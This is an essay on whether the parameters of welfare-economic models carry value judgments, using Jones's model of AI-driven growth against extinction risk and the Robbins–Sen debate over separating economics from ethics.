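# Facts and Values in the Parameters of Welfare-Economic Models

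## The charge, and a model to test it on

Welfare economics compares outcomes by how well people fare in them. Economists in the field define a measure of welfare, usually based on what people consume and how long they live, and look for the policy that maximizes it. Several economists have recently applied this method to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which might speed up economic growth far beyond anything on record but might also, many AI researchers warn, lead to human extinction. Their models reduce the choice to a few numbers: how likely extinction is in a given year, how fast incomes grow if it doesn't happen, and how much a year of life is worth relative to extra income.

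Critics object that some of these numbers depend on ethical decisions, but that readers see only the resulting figures, presented just like growth rates. For example, estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires deciding which events are bad enough to count as one, and valuing a year of life requires deciding whose valuation to use.

The complaint comes in more than one version. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, directed it at a model of AI regulation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman. CEI's *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* objects to the model's underlying growth framework, which economists also use to put a price on carbon emissions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay addressed to policymakers, objects only to the risk figure, which it calls speculation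 that "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". This second complaint is more about evidence than ethics, though the two are easy to confuse. A number can be a wild guess without containing any value judgment, since two people with the same scant evidence and opposite moral views might well make the same guess.

Politicians already cite results from these models. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a minister's lecture, reports the Stanford economist Charles Jones's finding that, in some calibrations, it is worth spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk even if future generations count for nothing. The minister concludes that nobody needs "heroic ethical assumptions" to take extinction seriously. If the critics are right, the models' parameter values already contain ethical assumptions. Whether the same charge applies to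 economics in general is an old dispute, and the economists Lionel Robbins, Amartya Sen and Partha Dasgupta and the philosopher Hilary Putnam all take different positions on it.

### When a number is purely technical

Economists sort statements into positive and normative. A positive statement describes what is the case, such as the claim that American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. A normative statement concerns what is good or what ought to be done, such as the claim that a 1% chance of extinction is too great a risk to take for faster growth. A parameter is a number that the modeller supplies from outside the model and holds fixed while solving it. A number by itself is not a statement, so assessing the charge requires a test that works on numbers.

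A parameter is purely technical if people who share all the evidence but differ in their ethics would have to agree on it. Suppose two modellers have the same evidence, but one cares only about people now alive while the other gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live. They must enter the same figure for the world's present population, but they can choose different figures for the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a model reduces the value of later benefits. The Australian lecture points out that a 5% rate, applied to human lives, makes Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. The two modellers can agree on that arithmetic and still disagree about whether to accept the rate.

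The words "would have to" in the test mean that agreement by luck does not make a number technical, and that disagreement arising from different evidence does not make it ethical. A number that fails the test is not necessarily arbitrary, since people can have better and worse reasons for an ethical view. Even if every number in Jones's model passes, the instruction that the planner pick the policy with the highest expected utility is still normative, but the charge concerns the numbers, not that instruction.

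A value judgment can get into a number through its definition, through its estimation, or through the role that the model gives it.

The probability of a catastrophe depends on how it is defined, even when the evidence is the same. In Jones's model, the catastrophe is the death of every human being. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models rules for slowing down AI laboratories, it is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, commenting on Jones's later work in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asked about catastrophes that leave everyone alive, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of political power. Some AI researchers speak of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly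 bad outcomes)*, asks what those other outcomes could be, which is hard to answer without a view on what makes extinction bad.

Values can influence an estimate even when everyone agrees on the definition. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any yearly extinction risk between 1% and 2%, and the modeller must choose a single figure. Because overstating the risk and understating it do different kinds of harm, a modeller who is more worried about extinction may choose 2%, while one who is more worried about lost growth may choose 1%.

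The role of a number is subtler, because the number may accurately measure something else. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn of this in their own model. Their standard curve for how the benefit of consumption tails off makes one representative person's willingness to shift consumption over time also determine humanity's willingness to accept existential risk. A reader could accept the measurement of the individual but reject this use of it. A modeller can also decline to give a number such a role. Gan reports both the probability of catastrophe and the value of the services that customers lose without converting one into the other, whereas Jones's model is designed to make that conversion.

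### Jones's model, step by step

*The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper by Jones (2023), builds the simplest model in which a hazard rate, a growth rate and a value of life all matter. A society can switch on a powerful AI, and it chooses only T, the number of years to leave the AI running.

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at the rate g, the growth boost. After T years it has risen from today's level c₀ to

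c = c₀ · e^(gT).

Running the AI is also dangerous. The hazard rate δ is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, but the probability of disaster grows a little more slowly than the sum, because the disaster can strike only once. Gan gives a worked case: a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11%. In the same way, the chance that humanity survives T years of Jones's AI is

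e^(−δT).

Jones then simplifies drastically. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, as if society rolled a single die on the day it chose T. If humanity survives, everyone consumes the constant amount c for ever after. If not, everyone is dead, and Jones gives death a utility of zero. A year of life at consumption c has utility u(c). With N people and a discount rate ρ, the whole future is worth N·u(c)/ρ, so the planner chooses T to make the following as large as possible:

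e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

Now let the AI run a moment longer. Consumption rises by the fraction g, which is worth g·c·u′(c) to each person in every future year, where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. Against this stands the chance δ of losing u(c) in every future year. Running on is worthwhile as long as

δ · u(c) ≤ g · c · u′(c).

Dividing both sides by c·u′(c) gives Jones's rule:

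δ · v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)).

The quantity v is the value of a year of life. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the utility of a year into money, and dividing by c converts that money into years of average consumption. Jones estimates that v is about 6 for the United States today, taking a year of life to be worth roughly $250,000 and annual consumption per person to be about $40,000. He gets the $250,000 from the value that economists attach to small reductions in the risk of dying.

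N and ρ cancel out because they multiply the loss and the gain alike. In every future year, everyone alive both bears the risk and gets the income. Economists' ethical disagreements are most often about the discount rate and the weight of future people, but neither affects the result here. A planner who cares only about people now alive considers a shorter future, but this shrinks both sides of the rule in the same proportion, so T is the same. At today's consumption, the rule contains only g, δ and v.

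The cancelling assumes that the end of humanity is exactly as bad as the deaths and lost years that make it up. Jones points out that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because for any one person both are a 10% chance of death. He adds that many people feel the two should not count the same, and that feeling could justify more caution than the model implies.

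With v = 6, suppose g is 10% a year, five times the historical American rate. If δ is 1%, then for every future year at stake, one more year of AI brings a 1% chance of losing something worth six years of consumption, an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should switch the AI on. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and the AI should stay off. Society should use AI only if g is more than six times δ, so with 10% growth the break-even hazard is about 1.7% a year.

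### How long the AI runs

To find out when the AI should stop, the planner needs to know how v changes as people get richer, and that depends on the curvature γ. Jones uses a family of utility functions common in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The larger γ is, the faster the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed the constant ū, however rich people become. The rest of the formula is then negative, so without ū a year of life would be worth less than death. With c₀ set to 1, Jones picks the ū for each γ that makes v equal 6 at today's consumption. This gives a ū of 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

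So the condition for switching the AI on is the same for each of these curves, which all pass through the same point today and differ only in where they go from there. As consumption grows, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, v climbs, and the AI should stop when v reaches g/δ. With logarithmic utility v climbs slowly, by the logarithm of consumption, so after T years it stands at 6 + gT. Setting this equal to g/δ gives

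T = (g/δ − 6)/g.

For g = 10% and δ = 1% that is (10 − 6)/0.1, or 40 years. With γ = 2 the value of life rises in a straight line with consumption, v = 7c − 1, and reaches 10 once consumption is 57% higher than today, after only four and a half years. Jones reports these results for 10% growth:

| Curvature γ | Years of use, δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Chance of extinction | Years of use, δ = 2% |
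|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

In Jones's model, a society with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction from AI in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. If the hazard rate were one percentage point higher, it would not use the AI at all. Jones says the two hazard rates are "completely made up" and that the range of uncertainty about the true rate surely includes both. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a May 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he also cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. He is open about the limits of his numbers, but that does not settle whether a better-informed modeller could fill them in without taking an ethical position.

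The formula for T implies that a safer AI leads the logarithmic planner to accept a higher total chance of extinction, because the AI is worth running for so much longer. The table does not show this, but the accumulated hazard, δT, is 1 − 6δ/g, which rises as δ falls. At a hazard of 1.5% a year, the planner stops after about 7 years, having accepted a 10% chance of extinction. At 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, by which time consumption per person would be over a million times today's, and the chance of extinction is about one half. As δ approaches zero, that chance approaches 63%.

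This pattern does not hold when curvature is very low. If γ is below about 0.83 and v is still 6 today, v falls as people get richer. Running the AI for a very long time can then be worthwhile even where a short run would do harm, so the condition that g exceed 6δ no longer determines whether to start. Jones concentrates on γ of 1 or more, where this does not happen.

The table comes from the working paper of November 2023. The final article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, and later accounts of the research agree with the working paper on logarithmic utility. SIEPR reports the one-in-three chance, the 50-fold gain, and no use of AI at all once the hazard doubles. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a set of slides from October 2025, gives 33% for logarithmic utility and 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3. The slides' figures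 are the largest one-time risk a society would accept for a permanent move to 10% growth, whereas the table shows the risk that builds up over a chosen number of years, so the 2% does not correct the table's 4% for γ = 2. The working paper also gives one-time cutoffs, from a second and richer model, and the slides' cutoff for γ = 2 is lower than the 4.9% given there.

The rule is simple partly because it assumes that the economy does not grow when the AI is off. An April 2024 forum post that extends the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, allows 2% growth without the AI and lets the risk arrive year by year. In a nearly logarithmic case, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15, and in some other cases the AI is no longer worth switching on. Ordinary growth also makes the rule depend on the discount rate again. If consumption grows at a rate g₀ after the AI stops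 and everything else in Jones's model stays the same, the rule for logarithmic utility becomes δ·(v + g₀/ρ) ≤ g, because extinction now destroys a future that would have kept getting richer. With g₀ at 2% and a discount rate of 1%, the growth boost has to be at least eight times the hazard rate instead of six. With a discount rate of 4%, six and a half times is enough.

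## Robbins's case for keeping ethics out of economics

In the 1920s most English economists believed that economics supported redistributing money from the rich to the poor. Arthur Cecil Pigou, the Cambridge professor who founded welfare economics, gave the standard argument. An extra pound matters less to people the more they already have, a pattern called diminishing marginal utility. A pound that buys a rich man rare wine would buy a poor man meat and bread. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou inferred that moving income from a richer man to a poorer man "of similar temperament" must raise total satisfaction, as long as the transfer does not shrink national income.

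Pigou knew that his conclusion depended on the two men being similar. He conceded that it would be seriously doubtful if the rich and the poor were two races, and the rich had an inborn capacity to get more satisfaction from any given income. He also considered the objection that poor people would waste money they were not used to having, and answered that a lasting rise in income gives them, or at least their children, time to develop the tastes and habits to enjoy it. This deals with differences that come from upbringing, but Pigou had no way to rule out inborn ones.

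Lionel Robbins, a young professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), accepted diminishing marginal utility for one person but denied that it applies between two in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (Robbins, 1932). People spend their first pounds on whatever matters most to them and later pounds on things that matter less. This gives an order of importance within one person's life, but no quantity to compare with somebody else's.

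Robbins compared two disagreements. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers bread to cake at certain prices, they can ask A or watch what A buys. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking does not help, because A and B may each claim to get more, and a blood test would not measure their satisfaction.

Observing people's choices does not help either, because it cannot show whether a transfer of income raises total utility. Suppose that one person has £100, another has £400, and the utility of each is the logarithm of income. Moving a pound from the richer to the poorer adds about 1/100 to the poorer person's utility and takes about 1/400 from the richer person's, so the total rises. It is highest when both have £250. If the richer person's utility is multiplied by ten, the loss becomes about 10/400, the transfer lowers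 the total, and the best split of the £500 gives the richer person about £455. But the richer person still ranks every purchase and every gamble as before, so both calculations are consistent with any choices an observer could see the two people make.

Robbins wrote that if a visitor from another civilisation claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, Europeans could call the claim hateful but could not refute it. Democracies assume that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction when they design taxes, much as courts assume that people are equally responsible for what they do. Robbins approved of the assumption and firmly believed that modern societies built on any other would be unstable, but he denied that science supports it.

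Robbins's argument looks weakest in extreme cases. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, retells Pigou's argument using Bill Gates and a person on the verge of hunger. Even if people vary a good deal, Putnam thinks it plausible that $1,000 means far more to the hungry person. Robbins would have to reply that this is a convention almost everyone shares. The economist Terence Hutchison objected in 1938 that scientists could define a comparison by people's observable reactions to stimuli. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, includes this among the serious early criticisms of the *Essay*. But Robbins's remark about blood applies here too, since somebody has to decide that the reaction fairly measures satisfaction.

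Robbins sometimes called comparisons of different people's satisfaction conventional or untestable and sometimes called them value judgments, but Scarantino points out that these are different. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, adds that such a comparison might be a factual claim that nobody can test. An untestable guess need not contain any ethics. But when the evidence can't settle the matter, people with different ethics need not make the same guess, and Robbins thought that they justify their guesses by general convenience or by "ultimate standards of obligation". The weight that a tax model gives to one person's satisfaction against another's therefore fails the test for a purely technical parameter.

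### The logical gulf

Robbins's other objection would hold even if satisfaction could be measured. If economists found that a tax raises total satisfaction, whether the government ought to levy it would still depend on whether the government has a duty to raise the total, which no measurement could settle. Economists can find out how much pork people will buy at each price by asking them or watching the market, but they cannot find out in this way whether it is wrong to value pork. Robbins saw a "logical gulf" between factual and ethical statements that nothing could bridge.

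Robbins also thought that keeping ethics and economics apart would shorten arguments. He imagined a committee made up of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on a text about the ethics of lending at interest, but they might manage a unanimous report on what happens when a state regulates the interest rate, or at least a majority report "with Lenin perhaps dissenting". Analysis can often help when people disagree about means, but when they disagree about ends, Robbins wrote, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or of live and let live. About the morality of charging interest, he wrote, "there is no room for argument". The economist Amartya Sen later disputed this last claim, on which Robbins's case depends more than it might seem to.

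Robbins had written that economists should think long and widely about ethics, just as botanists may have views on the layout of gardens. Many readers still thought he was telling economists to keep quiet about policy. Edwin Cannan, who had taught at the LSE, asked why anyone would endow a chair of economics if its holder did not know what "better off" means. In the preface to the second edition, Robbins added that an economist who is only an economist, and no genius, is "a pretty poor fish".

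Colander, in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, argues that the *Essay* was about economic science, which Robbins regarded as a narrow branch of economists' work. Policy advice belonged to another branch, "political economy", where he wanted economists to make value judgments freely. Colander relies partly on a lecture from 1981, but in it Robbins quotes a 1937 preface that makes the same distinction, so Robbins did not come to this view late in life. Colander suggests asking students whether economic theory proves that international trade makes countries better off. Those who answer yes have missed Robbins's point, because calling a country "better off" requires a value judgment.

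In scientific work, an economist may adopt any value as an assumption and work out what follows. Robbins described the form of this reasoning as "If you want to do this, then you must do that." A tariff on wheat is wasteful if the aim is to satisfy consumers as fully as possible. If the aim is to secure the food supply in case of war, the tariff is wasteful only if something cheaper would give the same security. Economists can also show that two aims conflict. For example, no government can keep both its prices and its exchange rate stable when conditions are changing at different rates in different countries. Robbins thought that most political difficulties came from people wanting incompatible things without realising it.

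### The Pareto criterion and the welfare function

Some of Robbins's younger colleagues accepted his ban on comparing satisfactions but still wanted to give scientific advice. One of them, John Hicks, readily accepted most of Pigou's conclusions and objected only to the grounds for them. The new grounds came from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and a situation is Pareto-efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no such change is possible. The definition requires no comparison between people because it compares each person only with himself or herself. The blog post *Value-free economics?* (2012) points out that the definition's terms are value-neutral.

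Almost every real policy harms someone, so the criterion by itself can justify very few of them. In 1939 Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor proposed a looser test, which a policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. A trade rule that gives exporters £10 million and costs textile workers £6 million would pass. Kaldor left politicians to decide whether the winners actually pay compensation. Scarantino recounts two objections that undermined the test. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass. In 1950 Ian Little pointed out that anyone who recommends a policy because it passes has already judged potential compensation to be a good aim. Economists still use the test, and Glick and Lozada (2025) argue that the usual case for free trade rests on it.

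Putnam objects to the Pareto criterion itself. People might favour it because they think everyone has an equally important right to maximise their own utility, but that is a value judgment, and a criterion chosen for that reason is not neutral. A reviewer in the libertarian Mises Review argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who shares Robbins's view of ethics. If ethical judgments are only subjective, the criterion has no more authority than any other preference. If the criterion is objectively right, then at least one ethical judgment can be objectively right, and there is no obvious reason why others could not be.

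Putnam's objection is correct, but it is a stronger objection to Hicks and Kaldor than to Robbins. A policy that enriches the richest tenth and leaves everyone else where they were is a Pareto improvement. A person who thinks inequality is bad in itself would still oppose it, and the *Essay* denies that economists can call such a preference uneconomic. Mongin notes that in 1981 Robbins acknowledged the importance of the Pareto principle and placed it in political economy, outside the science of economics.

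Abram Bergson in 1938, and Paul Samuelson after him, took another way out, which was to write the ethics into the mathematics openly. A Bergson-Samuelson social welfare function ranks situations by how well each person fares:

W = W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ),

where u₁ is the first person's utility and n is the number of people. The shape of W expresses an ethical belief. Pigou's belief makes W the sum of the utilities. Someone who cares only about the worst-off person makes W the smallest of them. Suppose one policy would give two people utilities of 10 and 4, and another would give them 7 and 6. The sum favours the 10 and 4, by 14 to 13, while the smallest utility favours the 7 and 6. The Pareto criterion cannot rank the two policies, because each is better for one person. Economists usually require only that W should not fall when somebody gains and nobody loses, which brings the Pareto principle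 in as one ethical belief among several.

Economists disagree about what Bergson and Samuelson achieved. *Abram Bergson*, a biographical memoir, credits Bergson with separating value judgments from testable relations more clearly than Robbins had. *Paretian Welfare Judgements and Bergsonian Social Choice* (1999) describes Bergson and Samuelson's function as a formal way of introducing an ethical belief so that economists can explore what it implies for policy, which puts the economist in the service of whoever holds the belief. Mongin reads both men as more ambitious. Bergson wanted economists to study a community's values and not merely accept them as data, and Samuelson insisted that welfare economics that makes value judgments belongs within economics.

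The economist Partha Dasgupta writes that Bergson and Samuelson's work established "the ethical foundations of the subject" and that these are now "a settled matter". *A Response to Dasgupta* (2007), a defence of Putnam, treats this as mere supposition. The word "foundations" seems to cover both the role of ethical beliefs in a welfare calculation and the reasons for holding them. Bergson and Samuelson showed where an ethical belief enters the calculation and that policies cannot be ranked without one, but they gave no reason for ranking policies by the sum of people's utilities rather than by the smallest utility.

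### If these are your values

Economists today can defend a welfare model with an argument that follows Robbins and Bergson. The modeller claims only that a certain policy follows if a reader holds certain values. The values in the model then belong to the reader who adopts them, and the modeller is responsible only for the reasoning.

Charles Jones's model of AI fits this defence well. Each entry in his table is a conditional claim about one pairing of curvature and hazard rate, and he offers none of them as a prescription. The table can also teach readers something about what they want, as Robbins hoped, for example by showing those who thought logarithmic utility harmless that it implies accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction.

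Jones's value of a year of life also avoids the comparisons of utility between people that Robbins ruled out. It is the ratio v = u(c)/(c·u′(c)), so multiplying someone's utility by ten multiplies the numerator and denominator equally and leaves v unchanged. Everyone in the model has the same income, risk and tastes, so the planner picks the running time that each person would pick alone.

This no longer holds once incomes differ. With logarithmic utility, and v equal to 6 at average consumption, v is about 5.3 for a person who consumes half the average and 6.7 for one who consumes twice as much. If AI boosts growth by 10% for everyone and carries a hazard of 1.6%, the expected loss from a year of AI, for every future year at stake, is equivalent to 8.5% of a year's consumption for the poorer person and 10.7% for the richer one. The poorer person therefore wants the AI on and the richer person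 wants it off. Either decision goes against one of them, so the planner needs a function like Bergson's, which depends on someone's view of how much each person counts.

The if-then defence covers only the conditions that readers can see and change. Jones's table lets them vary the curvature and the hazard rate, but it fixes v at 6 today and has no row for a reader who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the deaths involved. Conditions also lose detail when people repeat the results. The Australian minister who cited Jones mentioned that the finding holds in some calibrations, but that doesn't tell a listener which attitudes to risk and income the calibrations assume.

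In 1930 the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal held much the same view as Robbins, that economists could cut the politics out of their theories and leave a neutral science. He later came to think that values enter research long before the results. Myrdal (1944), in *An American Dilemma*, a study of race relations in the United States, called the attempt to keep valuations out "a hopeless and misdirected venture". He wrote that social scientists slip their valuations in by using loaded terms, or by adding something favourable about a group to "balance the picture". He wanted researchers to state their values at the outset, as explicit premises, and to let readers see how these direct the work.

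*The meaning of objectivity*, by Caldas and Neves, sets out the rules Myrdal gave in 1969 for choosing value premises. Researchers should start from values that people in the society actually hold, not simply announce their private opinions. These values should belong to large groups, or to small groups with a lot of power, and should not aim at the impossible. Where values conflict, the researcher can work with several sets. The rule about powerful groups is hard to accept in the case of AI, since it would admit the values of a few companies. People not yet born hold no values, so a researcher following Myrdal could take their interests into account only if somebody now alive cares about them.

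Robbins replied in 1981 that some propositions have no ethical content, such as the claim that prices tend to rise in a free market when demand exceeds supply. He seems right about that example. Myrdal's point that every question expresses an interest does not show that the answer is biased, because someone who studies extinction out of fear can still estimate its risk correctly. But Myrdal's advice also applies to choices that the if-then defence misses. Before entering any numbers, Jones decided that extinction would be the only catastrophe in his model and consumption the only benefit. Readers who change the curvature are still working within those decisions.

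### Whether the separation follows

Mongin argues that Robbins's conclusion, that economics and ethics can only stand side by side, does not follow from his premises. Robbins took one of these premises from the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a scholar can study the best means to someone's end without judging the end. Mongin replies that economists work with preferences, which rank whole combinations of results and costs, rather than with ends. He uses Robbins's example of Robinson Crusoe, who wants wood for a fence and for his fires but has too little for both. An economist who knows only these two ends cannot tell how much fence Crusoe would give up for a warmer evening.

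Somebody has to complete the ranking, and the client seldom does. A politician who asks for a better tax system with a balanced budget leaves the economist to construct all of it. A minister who wants both fast growth and human survival also leaves the ranking incomplete, because γ and v determine how much of one to give up for the other, and few ministers have a value of γ in mind. An economist can offer several values and let the minister choose, as Jones does, but the economist still decides which values to offer. Mongin adds that the principles economists use to complete a ranking, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, are arguably value judgments too.

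Robbins's other premise is David Hume's principle that nobody can deduce an "ought" from premises that contain only "is". Mongin accepts a version of it but thinks it proves very little. Economists can't derive a policy from facts alone, but the principle gives them no reason to start from facts alone. They could as well include "we should try to maintain full employment" among their assumptions. Mongin borrows a joke from the philosopher Charles Pigden: conclusions about hedgehogs do not follow from premises that never mention hedgehogs, but nobody concludes from this that the study of hedgehogs must be a separate science.

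In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Mongin rejects both Robbins's separation and Myrdal's view that values permeate all social science. He has some sympathy for a milder argument from John Neville Keynes, who thought that the search for causes goes better when it is not mixed with practical demands. That argument supports keeping two branches of economics apart, but it still allows a normative branch. If Colander is right, Robbins also allowed one, which he called political economy, and much of the disagreement is over whether to call it a science.

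One remaining disagreement is about more than terminology. According to Mongin, Robbins needed the claim that value judgments are matters of feeling, which people can express or fight over but cannot reason about. The "thy blood or mine" passage comes close to making that claim. The logical positivists, a school of philosophers, were defending this view, called emotivism, at about the time of the *Essay*. Mongin reports that most philosophers of ethics now reject it, and that even those who accept it would probably allow that people can discuss values rationally. If they can, Buddha and Lenin may have been able to reason with each other about usury more than Robbins supposed.

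## Sen's case that values can be argued about

Robbins had remarked that disputes about the morality of lending at interest leave no room for argument. In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen asked how Robbins could know this. Putnam, who quotes the paper at length, points out that Sen started from a theory that seems to favour Robbins, the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that a value judgment expresses agreement to a command. On this view, somebody who says the state should abolish capital punishment is agreeing to "Let us abolish capital punishment". The logical positivist A. J. Ayer had argued that there are no logical or scientific reasons for value judgments, and that only sociologists can explain why people respond well to some facts and badly to others. Sen thought that Ayer and Robbins had both overlooked differences between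 kinds of value judgment.

### Compulsive and basic judgments

Sen calls a value judgment compulsive if anyone who makes it must also agree to the matching command, whatever the reasons against it. A non-compulsive judgment leads to the command only if the speaker holds no other value judgment that favours a different choice. For example, someone can call one coat nicer than another and still buy the other because the nicer one costs too much or is out of fashion. Many political disagreements begin with non-compulsive judgments. One official may praise an AI programme because it would make people richer, while another condemns it because it would endanger them. Each can accept what the other says, and they disagree only when they ask which reason is stronger.

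A value judgment is basic for a person if no change in their factual beliefs, however far-fetched, would make them give it up. All other value judgments are non-basic. Sen's example of a non-basic judgment is that a rise in national income at base-year prices indicates a better economic situation. (Using base-year prices means valuing every year's output at the prices of one fixed year, so that inflation does not look like growth.) Suppose that in a country of 100 people, 90 earn £10,000 a year and ten earn £100,000. The next year the 90 earn £8,000 and the ten earn £130,000. National income has risen by about 6%, from £1.9 million to £2.02 million, but nine people in ten have lost a fifth of their income.

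Sen would ask those who hold the judgment whether they would still say the economic situation had improved. If they say no, the judgment was non-basic. Their deeper values need not have changed. They were probably using national income as a sign of something else, such as how well most people live, and it is a reliable sign only in some circumstances.

One judgment can also depend on another. A person may think the government should not let the money supply grow faster than output, because he believes that such growth causes inflation. If economists refute that theory, he may fall back on the judgment that the government should do nothing that causes inflation. That judgment may depend on another factual belief, perhaps that inflation ruins pensioners, and so on until he reaches a judgment that no fact would change. Sen remarks that people who held only basic judgments would need no facts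 to answer any moral question they could answer at all, and that such people are rare.

### The reply to Robbins

Robbins could have accepted all of this, and would have said that the admirer of national income was wrong about a means, not an end. But Sen objects that nobody can tell in advance which disputes are about ends. One opponent of usury may believe that it ruins poor borrowers, and another that God forbids it. Evidence about how poor families manage when nobody will lend to them might change the first opponent's mind. Robbins assumed, without giving a reason, that the judgments on both sides of the usury question must be basic.

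No test can show that a value judgment is basic, meaning that the person would hold it whatever the facts were. Asking people is inconclusive, because nobody has considered every possible set of facts. Someone who says that killing is never justified may not have thought about a hijacked plane heading for a full stadium. An opponent can keep describing such cases. If one of them changes the person's mind, the judgment was non-basic, but if none has done so yet, the next one still might. In Sen's words, "some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic". So neither the people in a dispute about ends nor an economist listening to them can be certain that argument is useless.

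This does not prove that argument will succeed. Sen accepts that if a judgment is basic, no factual discovery can count against it. Two people with conflicting basic judgments could learn all the facts and still disagree. Nobody can prove that a dispute has reached this point, but repeated failure to persuade either side is some evidence that it has. Robbins could have fallen back on the weaker claim that some disputes are very probably beyond argument.

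People can still disagree about non-basic judgments after they have seen all the evidence. Suppose that two people approve of rising national income, but one would stop approving if the poor lost 10% of their income and the other only if the loss reached 30%. Neither judgment is basic. When the poor lose 20%, as in the country above, the two disagree while accepting the same figures, because they differ over how much a gain to the rich counts against a loss to the poor. A parameter that expressed this trade-off would fail the test for being purely technical. Sen's argument does not change that, but it gives a reason to expect that people can argue about such a parameter.

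Putnam notes that even Hans Reichenbach, a logical positivist, accepted that facts bear on values that people derive from other values. Sen went further and doubted that anyone can identify basic values, meaning those not derived from others. The American philosopher John Dewey went further still and denied that a rational person needs any basic values.

### What to count, and how much

Sen later argued that economists make value judgments even when they are only describing something. In *Description as Choice* (1980), he argued that anyone describing a situation has to choose which true statements about it matter for the purpose. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), he applied this to measuring how well people live. A person's life includes an enormous number of activities and states, such as being well nourished or being able to entertain friends, and deciding which to count "is itself a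 valuational exercise".

A selective description can still be true or false, as someone who agrees with Robbins could reply, but a measure of welfare is a sum, and leaving something out gives it a weight of zero. In Jones's richer model, for example, with γ = 2 and growth of 10%, the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking is 4.9% if AI only raises incomes and 29% if it also halves the death rate. Whether AI would halve the death rate is a question of fact, but a modeller who expected it to and still counted only income would be making a judgment about what matters.

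Sen also thinks people can argue about what to count. He challenges the view that happiness alone measures how well someone lives by describing a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made content. He finds it impossible to believe that this person is doing well just because they are content. The example shows people who hold the view a consequence they probably cannot accept, without giving them any new evidence.

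Moral philosophers routinely argue like this, and Sen thinks economists lose by ignoring them. Putnam quotes Sen's conclusion that welfare economics "can be substantially enriched by paying more attention to ethics". Putnam adds that economists who defend utilitarian measures of well-being are already in an ethical debate, so they have to consider the arguments against utilitarianism.

People who agree on what to count may still disagree about how much each thing counts. They need no weights when one option is better in some respect and worse in none. In other cases economists usually choose exact weights, but Sen suggests that people can settle for a range. Suppose everyone agrees that only consumption and survival matter, and that one extra percentage point of extinction risk offsets a gain in consumption of between 5 and 8 percentage points. Jones's value of life, 6, is within this range.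 The policies below are invented, and the last three columns give each policy's gain in consumption minus its weighted risk.

| Policy | Gain in consumption | Extinction risk | Net gain, weight 5 | Net gain, weight 6 | Net gain, weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | 17% | 2% | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Cautious AI | 10% | 1% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both AI policies are better than having no AI at every weight in the range, so people who disagree about the weight can still agree to rule out having no AI. They cannot rank the two AI policies, because the fast one is better at weights below 7 and worse at weights above 7. The result is a partial ranking, and Sen asks why economists should prefer being "precisely wrong" to being "vaguely right". If discussion narrowed the range to between 5 and 6.5, the fast policy would be better throughout. A modeller who entered 6 from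 the start would also find the fast policy better, but readers might not notice that this result depends on a disputed number.

Sen thinks the weights are a matter for public discussion. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) points out that people can agree that economic equality and personal liberty are both important and still weigh them differently, even after listening to one another. They can still act on what they agree about. Adam Smith probably wanted a larger role for markets than Mary Wollstonecraft did, but both wanted to abolish slavery, and they could agree on that without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like.

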